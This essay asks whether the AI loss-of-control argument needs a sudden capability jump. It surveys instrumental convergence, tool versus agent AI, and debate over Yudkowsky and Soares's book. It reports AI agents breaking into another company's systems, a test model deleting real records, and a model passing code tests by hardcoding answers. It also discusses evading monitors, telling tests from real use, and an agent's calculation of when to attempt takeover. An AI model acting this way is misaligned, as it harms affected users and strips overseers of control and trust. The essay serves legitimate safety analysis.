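# Does the loss-of-control argument about AI need a capability jump, or can the danger grow from small additions to language models?

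## The argument, and what "a capability jump" can mean

The loss-of-control argument is that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) system will pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that people will be unable to correct it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised versions of this concern. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked at a conference in November 2026, as reported by the Hindustan Times, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

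Some of the best-known statements of the argument, from the 2000s, described a machine that improves its own design and suddenly surpasses human abilities. The leading AI systems of 2026 are instead language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Their makers have extended them piece by piece with further training, tools, memory and longer tasks. Some critics think the argument fails without a sudden jump, while some defenders think it never needed one. The two sides often misunderstand each other, because "jump" has several meanings and because the argument has several parts, each of which may or may not depend on a jump.

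### What counts as losing control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, applies the term "loss of control" wherever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

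The difference matters for real cases. In July 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no human directed the individual steps. People did stop the activity. In the Hindustan Times report, Russell counts the episode as a loss of control that has already happened. It does not meet the stricter standard, because people regained control. The Panel treats it as a warning of one possible route to losing control, and adds that stopping this activity does not show that people will keep control of more capable systems.

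According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, early writers mostly treated it as a threshold that a system either has or has not crossed. The paper itself treats it as a matter of degree. Defining loss of control as a single irreversible moment partly assumes that something sudden must happen. The Panel's wording leaves this open, but it should also cover correcting a system, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does. The code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model. With that addition, loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. How much harm follows, and whether people ever regain control, are separate questions.

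### The four premises

Writers divide the argument in various ways. Four premises cover it:

1. Capability: an AI system becomes able to overpower human attempts to control it.
2. Agency: the system pursues goals over long tasks.
3. Misalignment: some of those goals are ones that its makers and users did not intend.
4. Failed correction: people do not fix this in time.

If all four are true of a system at the same time, people lose control of it, but the conclusion doesn't follow if any one is missing. For example, a brilliant system that only answers questions lacks agency, and a capable system with an odd goal does limited damage if someone quickly notices the goal and retrains the system.

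The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes at least two ways unintended goals can arise. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot.

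The usual explanation for why a mistake of this sort would set a system against people is that the system develops instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Money, computing power, passwords and continued operation help with almost any task, so a system whose final goal is harmless may still gather resources or get in the way of people who would switch it off. In Russell's account, the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, because OpenAI asked its systems to do well on a cybersecurity exam and they stole information from another company to do so.

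Other authors merge or split these premises. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, names three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar division to score 13 language models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring. They multiplied the scores because they reasoned that risk rises only where all three coincide. For example, a hypothetical model that scored 0.9 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would have a product of about 0.08. Raising evasion to 0.3 would triple the product to about 0.24, with no change in capability.

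The team then ran each model through 400 simulated cases, and counted a failure only when the model completed a harmful objective and got past a monitor. The combined score correlated with the models' failure rates at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match, and at 0.57 across individual models and scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability, yet Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which is some evidence that capability alone does not determine the risk. The 0.84 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers built every scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, so the tests share their design with the scores they were meant to check.

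The classic argument concerns only systems that actively pursue the wrong goals, so its four premises also leave out some routes to loss of control. People might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they lose control through dependence, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes separately as "passive" loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

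### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network, a program with many adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed it large amounts of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model gives every possible token a probability, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher one. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text. Nothing in this procedure rewards the model for causing anything to happen in the world.

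Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human raters. For mathematics and programming, it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests, and the training then rewards any text that succeeds at the task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more pre-training.

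An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment and adjusts them to reach a goal, as chess engines and self-driving cars do. A language model on its own only returns text, so engineers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, or harness. This is ordinary software that carries out the actions the model writes down, returns the results to it as new text, and repeats the process. The scaffold may include a web browser, a memory file or a command line.

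Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, consider this loop to be what separates an agent from a prompt. They add that a scaffold alone does not make an agent competent. Current agents owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. They also caution that an agent "plans" only in the sense that its outputs would count as planning if a person had produced them. The word does not imply understanding or intent, and the same caution applies to vocabulary across the whole subject.

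### Four meanings of "jump"

In the strict sense, a capability jump is a break from the earlier trend in measured capability. The atomic bomb is a standard example. Chemical explosives had improved slowly for a long time, and then the bombs of 1945 released thousands of times more energy for their weight. No weapon of intermediate strength came between them, because a fission chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. The equivalent in AI would be a model whose results are far above the trend set by earlier models.

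Growth can also be very fast and still continuous. In July 2026 the UN Panel said that the complexity of AI systems' tasks was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. If we measure complexity by how long a task would take a person, a system that manages one-hour tasks would reach 40-hour tasks after about 21 months at the faster rate and 37 at the slower. Someone who compared only the start and the end would see a jump, even though the growth followed a single curve. Whether growth looks like a jump also depends on which curve we fit to it. The industrial revolution looks like a break on a chart of world output over the last ten thousand years, but a single accelerating curve fits the data fairly well.

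The confusion is common in debates about "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A takeoff could be over within months without any break in the trend.

In a threshold effect, a small, smooth change in some underlying quantity produces a large change in consequences. Suppose a program copies itself to other computers while defenders keep deleting the copies. If each copy sets up an average of 0.9 new ones before it is deleted, a thousand copies dwindle to about five in 50 generations. If each sets up 1.1, they grow to about 117,000. The program has become only a little over a fifth better at copying itself, which would look unremarkable on a chart of its skill. Real defenders would change their tactics, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

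Finally, people speak of a jump when an unchanged model gains new access. The Hindustan Times reported that between July and September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which models under test were connected to the internet by mistake. One of the models, Opus 4.7, reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. On a closed network, the same model could have attacked only a simulation. Access also includes permissions, such as authority to run code, make payments or open accounts, which a person can grant in an afternoon.

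### Which premise might need which jump

Most people look for the jump in capability. A sudden break from the trend could put a system beyond human control before anyone had prepared for it. But steady growth also passes any fixed level if it continues long enough, and broad access may lower the capability needed for loss of control, since an agent that already has the administrator's password does not have to break in. Using evidence from before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant abilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control in its strict sense. It is an open question whether small improvements can add up to the remaining capability.

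For agency, a jump could mean new access or a threshold effect. An engineer can put a scaffold around a model in a day, which sharply changes the model's situation without changing the model itself. Long tasks also require reliability, so a smooth improvement might take an agent from nearly always failing at them to mostly succeeding. Alternatively, agency may accumulate during training, with no moment at which it begins.

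Misalignment may not need a jump. The program that ran to the coin's old spot had the wrong goal even though its abilities were very modest. A jump could still affect whether testing reveals misalignment. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and one that did so reliably might behave well in every test and differently in real use. A more basic question is whether language models have goals in the relevant sense, and a rise in capability would not obviously settle it.

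Whether correction fails depends on how quickly people respond relative to how quickly the systems improve. People need time to notice a fault, agree that it is one, and repair it. After a trend break they may have no time, which could be the main reason a capability jump would matter. Continuous growth should produce earlier, weaker failures to learn from, but these help only if people learn from them faster than the systems improve and the systems do not get better at hiding them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, but this does not establish how much time people have or whether slower growth would give them enough.

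There are four main views on these questions. The first is that agency comes with capability, because any system that can finish long and difficult tasks must already steer around obstacles towards outcomes, however it was built. The second is that the argument needs a jump, because without one people would meet misaligned systems while those systems were still weak and would correct them. The third is that people can lose control in small steps, as systems gain tools, memory and authority through additions that each look harmless. The fourth is that language models have no goals and merely predict the next token. *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to this last view that training on tasks gives the models goals.

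## The view that agency comes with capability

On this view, people cannot build very capable AI without also building agents, even if they intend to build something else. The argument covers both what a system would do once it had a goal and why a capable system would have a goal at all. The view's defenders developed most of the argument before modern language models existed, so their examples are chess robots and route planners.

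### What follows from having a goal

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out the first half of the argument in a 2008 conference talk and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot predicts where each action would lead and picks the one it expects to win the most games. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it picks actions that keep it plugged in. More computing power would let it search more moves, and money would buy computing power, so it picks actions that bring in both. Because its goal covers only chess, it doesn't count theft or violence against a plan.

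Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorted these tendencies into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that a system acts on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". A designer could in principle block any of them by adding goals that outweigh it, but has to do so deliberately.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the idea the form that most later writers use. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called it the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue the same instrumental goals. He derived five of these by asking what would help an agent whose goal extends into the future:

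- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can act next year to bring its goal about.
- Goal preservation: if the agent has a different goal next year, its actions will serve the new goal instead of the present one.
- Better thinking: an agent that reasons well makes fewer mistakes in choosing its actions.
- Better technology: efficient methods get more of what the agent is after from the same materials.
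- Resources: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

A modest goal does not obviously avoid the problem. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as checking has no downside for it and it has no better option.

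Bostrom paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we cannot count on a very intelligent system to adopt decent goals by itself.

He also attached conditions that matter for weaker systems. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise that an intermediate aim would help. An agent may find that resources are not worth pursuing if it has no easy way to acquire them or if it faces rivals of similar power. The thesis therefore predicts much more about a system far beyond human ability than about a mediocre one.

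*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program cannot act outside the search space its programmers defined. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which represent a board and its legal moves but not a power cable, and have no move that would protect one. Omohundro's robot, however, models the wider world and its own place in it. His argument therefore applies only to systems that can represent their own shutdown and do something about it, and a program does not gain either ability by getting better at chess.

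### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether advanced AI would have goals at all. He raised the point in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), and developed it a year later in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part.

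Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore the result. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that differ in one step. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the action and its likely consequences to a person. A programmer who can write one version can usually write the other.

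Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a tool to trick anyone, since it contains no instruction to bring about an outcome. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run this way. He also noted that Omohundro assumed the point in dispute by defining an AI as a system that has goals and acts on them.

### Does rationality supply the goals?

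Omohundro also argued from circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They would keep travelling in a circle, paying for every trip, and never end up better off by their own standards. Anyone who noticed could make money by selling them each trip.

Economists have proved that an agent avoids this kind of loss only if it acts as though it maximises expected utility. This means that each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the agent always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Omohundro expected that a system able to redesign itself would find and remove its own inconsistencies. It would end up consistently pursuing some definite goal, however messily its makers had built it.

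Bostrom was more doubtful, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises the deeper objection that consistency does not amount to having a goal in the ordinary sense. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns one to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does and zero to all others. Nobody can exploit this robot, yet it doesn't gather resources or resist being switched off. Since any behaviour fits some utility function, we can't predict behaviour from the theorem alone. Karnofsky had made the same observation about Google Maps.

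The best reply is based on what people want AI for rather than on the theorem. Developers train and sell systems to produce results in the world, such as working software or a profitable trade, and a system that reliably produces such results behaves as if it had preferences about the world. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but the case then depends on demand and training, which could in principle favour tools rather than agents.

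### Why tools might turn into agents

Tallinn replied to Karnofsky that a tool is only one short program away from being an agent. Someone could write a "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action and carries it out. In his example, the program queries the tool about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a tool this powerful would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world. He added that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the two, and he thought connecting them was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

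The scaffolds around today's language models are master programs of this kind. Karnofsky was right that software can separate planning from acting, but developers have found it easy and tempting to join them. He had anticipated the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of rivals. He thought the right response was security measures to stop them, and that a theory of how to give agents good goals would not help with people who ignored ordinary caution.

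Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the tool is less safe than it sounds even if nobody connects it to anything. A planner cannot examine every possible action, so its suggestions depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for. The tool must also explain its suggestions to people. Yudkowsky's example is a DNA sequence that the tool recommends for making a protein that cures cancer. People may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted, and then their approval protects them very little.

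If the designers respond by having the program choose the explanation with the best predicted effect on the user, the program is selecting its output for its influence on a person. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that he will soon die, because it predicts that the resulting despair will make the report true at no cost. A designer could avoid this failure by separating the search for an answer from the choice of how to present it, but the example shows that requiring a program to only give answers is not enough to specify a safe one.

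Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that if a person asks a tool for the best plan to achieve almost any goal, that plan might be to turn the tool into an agent with the same goal. This is because the tool is one of the resources available for the plan, and may be the most capable thing the person owns. The plan need not include this as an explicit step. It might just have people consult the tool constantly and follow its advice.

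The argument requires a planner that searches widely enough to find such plans and a person who adopts one. Despite the title, it does not require the tool to want anything. Some readers objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would do just that. Armstrong replied that stopping afterwards does not restrict what the plan contains. He conceded that he had only a toy example and that it was an open question how far it extends to real systems.

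The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave two broader arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first is economic. If a person who approves each decision accounts for half the time a trading system takes, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. As the software improves, keeping the person involved becomes a greater disadvantage. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from the human opponent's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

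Gwern's second argument is that choosing actions improves learning itself. A medical trial that adjusts as results arrive can often use a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Similarly, an AI system can learn more from less data if it chooses which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can always match tools, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. Where other actions help, the agent can do better.

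The economic argument has held up well, though, as Gwern accepts, law, liability or fear of accidents can counteract the pressure it describes. The argument about learning is weaker. The proof concerns the best possible agent and assumes that it has enough data to learn when to leave its extra actions unused. Gwern also counts many choices inside the program as actions, such as which parts of an input a neural network focuses on, but a system can make those choices well without steering anything in the outside world. Language models learned a wide range of skills with little agency, by predicting fixed collections of text. But the more recent shift towards reinforcement learning is what one would expect if Gwern's argument is right.

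### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), connects capability and agency more directly. He uses "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The definition doesn't depend on feelings or on how the system works inside. In this sense, a chess engine wants checkmate if it wins however its opponent plays.

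Soares claims that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things in this sense are almost the same by definition, and that both are matters of degree. Any long plan runs into problems that nobody can list in advance. A system that turned to something else after each surprise would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to its target. On this view, we can't expect AI to take over long projects while remaining as passive as a chatbot that answers single questions.

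An invented example shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a task has 100 steps, obstacles appear independently on 5% of them, and any obstacle the system fails to overcome ruins the task. Without recovery, the chance of finishing is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the system recovers from nine obstacles in ten, only 0.5% of steps ruin the task, and the chance of finishing is 0.995^100, or about 61%. In general, the chance is (1 − f(1 − r))^n, where f is the obstacle rate, r is the recovery rate and n is the number of steps.

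| Obstacles the system recovers from | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| Half | 8% | Almost zero |
| Nine in ten | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99 in 100 | 95% | 61% |

So if obstacles are common, training that rewards finished long tasks will strongly favour recovery. But the calculation doesn't show where the recovery comes from. A person might step in, or the scaffold might retry. Cutting the obstacle rate from 5% to 0.5% would also give 61% without any recovery, and factories succeed in roughly this way, by preventing surprises.

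It also does not show that the goal outlasts the task. Navigation software calculates a new route after every wrong turn, but it stops when the driver arrives. The loss-of-control argument also requires the system to treat people's attempts to stop it as obstacles. Whether it does depends on its goal. If the goal is "finish the report unless the user calls it off", a user who calls it off is not an obstacle to that goal.

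Soares separately claims that the target need not be the one that developers trained for. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and they came to want food, warmth and friends, which at the time led to descendants. Humans later invented contraception. Similarly, an AI system might acquire a mix of aims that went along with success in training but later diverged from it. Soares says he offers less argument for this claim than for the first. The analogy is also limited because developers can test and retrain a model, while evolution could not look ahead.

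*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more recent example. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly instead of writing code that solved the problem. Users clearly did not want this, but the model's target may have matched what training rewarded, since a program that cheats successfully also passes the tests. The case is better evidence of a badly chosen reward than of a hidden goal, and distinguishing the two takes controlled experiments.

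### Services in place of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, rejects the picture of AI as one mind with one goal. He traces that picture to an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposes that advanced AI could instead consist of many services, each doing a bounded job such as translating, designing or testing. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could do everything a general intelligence could, without any single system pursuing a goal across all the tasks.

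The best reply is that a collection of services can be an agent even if no single service is one. A calculator is a tool, but it can be part of an automatic trading system that pursues profit. A company that wanted a factory designed, built and run would have reason to link the services together, and the linked system would have to recover from surprises as Soares describes. Language models have also blurred the boundaries Drexler draws between services, because one model can translate, design and test. Still, his proposal counts against the idea that agency is unavoidable. People can choose to keep jobs bounded and check the work that passes between them, and they would mainly lose speed and money by doing so.

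### How far instrumental convergence goes

Philosophers have asked whether a system with lasting goals would seek power, and have mostly found weaker support for this than Bostrom did.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires and applies standard decision theory to her choices. He finds that she leans towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom supposed, and towards choices that leave less to chance. For plans that involve seeking power, two tendencies conflict. An early step that opens up more options begins more of the possible plans, so random desires are more likely to favour one of them. But those plans tend to be less predictable, which counts against them. Gallow says he has "no idea" which tendency would be stronger in a given decision.

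One reply is that developers select systems that succeed at ambitious tasks rather than picking goals at random, and money, access and computing power make success more likely at most of those tasks. This strengthens the case for convergence, but the case then depends on facts about training that we can't derive from decision theory.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the thesis contains at least some truth but may have limited value for prediction, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, a seat in parliament and a large laboratory are both forms of power, but they are useful for different things. The thesis is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because such power would serve almost any goal.

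David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a related objection. Even if some power would help with many goals, it does not follow that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Bostrom's paperclip agent is a possible answer, since it never reaches a natural stopping point. But the example works only if the agent can gain more resources without risking anything it cares about, and a conflict with humanity would usually carry a serious risk of failure.

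Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, and once it has dropped the goal, it can no longer fail in this way. One possible reply uses Omohundro's robot as an example. Before its goals change, the robot can foresee that a version of itself that also plays checkers will win less chess, so preventing the change is a means to the goal it still has. This reply works for agents that plan far ahead and judge the future by their present goal, but it has less force for a system whose goals come from each new instruction.

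### Whether any step needs a jump

None of these arguments requires a break in the trend of measured capability. Omohundro relied on self-improvement to make systems consistent, but a series of small redesigns would do this as well as a sudden one. In Tallinn's and Gwern's arguments, a tool becomes an agent when people connect it to the world or stop checking its output. Either change may suddenly increase the tool's access to the world.

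Soares's argument allows for threshold effects. In the table above, raising the recovery rate from 90% to 99% takes the system from almost always failing at 1,000 steps to succeeding more often than not. To someone who watched only the finished tasks, the system would seem to become an agent quite suddenly.

Instrumental convergence can produce an even sharper change. Bostrom notes that an agent might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation served its goal, and turn on them once conflict served it better. In another invented example, an agent expects 100 units of what it values from cooperating, 1,000 from a successful attempt to seize control, and none from a failed attempt. With a 9% chance of success, an attempt is worth 90 units on average, so the agent cooperates. At 11% it is worth 110, so the agent makes the attempt. A small gain in ability has reversed its behaviour. The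 example assumes an agent that already has a lasting goal and chooses by this calculation, but if such agents are possible, steady progress could still lead to abrupt changes in behaviour. Whether people would get more than one chance to correct such an agent depends on what they could have learned from its weaker predecessors.

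## The view that the argument needs a jump

Some critics accept that advanced AI systems may have goals, and may even resist control, but deny that disaster must follow if people can first learn from weaker systems. They think an argument that predicts certain catastrophe must assume a jump in capability, even if its defenders say otherwise. Their main target is an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky developed in the 2000s and restated with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

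### The 2008 argument

Yudkowsky made the original case in writings mostly from 2005 to 2008. Clara Collier's review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible* (2025), summarises his case as a feedback loop. An AI that is better than people at AI research designs another that is even better at it, and the loop continues until a single system exceeds all of humanity combined in every mental ability. Yudkowsky's circle called this an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM".

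Whether such a loop explodes depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose an AI needs 12 months to double some measure of its own ability. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take just under two years, which resembles an explosion. AI can also improve AI without an explosion. If the problems get harder exactly as fast as the AI gets better at solving them, each doubling takes 12 months and ten take a decade. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, ten take about 26 years.

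Even the first case contains no trend break, since the same rule holds throughout. Max Harms (2025) makes a similar point in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, noting that the forecast scenario *AI 2027* arrived at an intelligence explosion by extrapolating existing trends.

Speed mattered to the 2008 argument mainly because it left no time for correction. Collier thinks speed also explained the misalignment, because she reads Yudkowsky as claiming that an AI's values would change abruptly while it improved itself. Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead recalls the problem being that nobody knew how to write the right values into a program, or a process that would arrive at them. If Harms is right, the argument for misalignment did not depend on a jump even in 2008.

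Yudkowsky predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but Collier observes that it has spent a good deal of time there. Yudkowsky also doubted neural networks for years, which he has since called a mistake. These errors are a reason to distrust his forecasts of how AI develops. They are weaker evidence against the feedback loop, because it would reach full strength only once AI did most of the research.

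### Before and after

The 2025 book puts less weight on the loop. Harms defends the book with a summary of its argument by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. According to that summary, machines can in principle surpass people at everything, and developers train AI systems but cannot specify their values. Wildeford adds that training for general competence produces goals that nobody chose, that almost any goal makes power useful, and that people have only one chance to get the goals right. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's.

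Most of these steps do not involve speed. The last one might. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it as the difficulty of "navigating the gap between before and after", in a passage Steven Adler quotes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers have to align the system before the gap, and the alignment has to hold afterward, because if it fails nobody will be left to try again.

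Logically, this does not require a jump. If AI ever becomes able to take over, some system or group of systems will be the first with that ability. Nobody can have observed how AI behaves when takeover is a real option, because no earlier system had the option. A defender of *The Problem*, MIRI's essay setting out its case, compares the situation to raising a dragon in a city. People can safely study a baby dragon, but a grown one could burn the city down. What they learned from the baby has to work on the adult the first time, however long the dragon takes to mature.

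The logic also doesn't show that tests done before the first real use are unreliable. Every bridge and aircraft has a first use, and engineers still trust tests when the test conditions resemble the real ones. Another participant in the discussion of *The Problem* gives the example of car crash tests, which are strong evidence because the cars on the road are almost exact copies of the cars in the tests. Satellites are harder to test realistically, because gravity still acts on the components when engineers put them in a vacuum chamber.

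Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The first claim is nearly true by definition, so any prediction of failure has to rest on the second, or on a weaker version in which people learn something but not enough. A capability jump would be one reason to believe either version, because earlier lessons might be useless for a system that differed greatly from everything before it.

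### The case against certain doom

Collier argues that the book by Yudkowsky and Soares depends on a capability jump. Without "some radical discontinuity", she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. In her reading, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that existing systems differ too much from superintelligence to teach us how to control it. Yet AI has improved along fairly predictable curves, and the book devotes only two sentences of its introduction to fast takeoff. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

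In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, objects to the division into before and after. He notes that different skills pass human level at different times, so he doubts that AI will become superhuman at any single moment. He pictures a long series of models, each a little more capable than the last and trusted with a little more. Developers would then never have to leap from a chatbot that gives out a drug recipe to a system that can take over the world. They would apply what they learned from all the models so far to the next one.

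Barak argues that this series could end in a surprise takeover only if every model along the way hid its intentions perfectly, at a stage when it did nothing else perfectly. He expects harms to grow well before one could kill everyone. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 fits that forecast, although one incident cannot show that later failures will also come in manageable steps. Barak can still imagine people failing to respond well, having "had many shots and missed them all".

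Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds a different gap in the argument. He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it with today's techniques in a world like today's. But by the time someone builds it, people may already have lived with powerful AI for years. Researchers would have more experience of AI systems that misbehave, and they could use weaker systems to help with the work. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the claim that none of this would change the outcome, which their argument requires.

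A critic of *The Problem* estimates that a takeover would be about a third as likely if AI spent about three years near human level before becoming wildly superhuman. This is one person's judgment, but it shows why an argument that doom is likely has to account for such a period.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes how people might use those years. They could first align a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next, and so on upwards. He thinks it is therefore a mistake to ask only whether humans can align a vastly superior system. Each gap would be smaller, but there would be more of them to cross. If ten steps each had an independent 95% chance of success and any failure was final, the chance of completing all ten would be only about 60%. If people could repair failures at the first eight steps but not the last two, it would be about 90%. MacAskill's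 plan therefore depends at least as much on catching and fixing early mistakes as on the size of each step.

### Why defenders think speed is beside the point

Yudkowsky and Soares address the objection in the book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They write that their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They also think sudden changes are likely, and cite nuclear chain reactions and the difference between chimpanzees and humans as precedents, but they use these examples to argue that people should act early, since little time may remain once the danger is obvious.

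Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people have discovered late and have one chance to deflect. Much of their experience launching spacecraft is relevant, but a miss would still be irreversible. He agrees that a long period with weaker AI would help. If a weaker system tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with a system strong enough to succeed. He considers present work on alignment insufficient, but he does not claim that it is irrelevant.

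That seems a fair correction of Collier, but it also makes the defenders' task harder. To show that the work is insufficient, they have to say roughly how much is missing, and they can't do that with the dragon comparison. A critic in the same discussion says that a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. The two places differ, but rarely in ways that affect the machine.

The defender with the dragon replies with an example in which two dozen things change between the AI people can safely test and the AI that could kill them. People notice early signs of 12 of the changes and foresee another 6, which leaves 6 surprises. If each surprise had an independent 10% chance of being fatal, people would survive all six about 53% of the time. At 1% each they would survive 94% of the time, and at 50% less than 2%. The chance of survival could therefore be high or close to zero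 with the AI improving just as suddenly in each case. The defenders would still have to estimate the actual number of surprises and how likely each is to be fatal.

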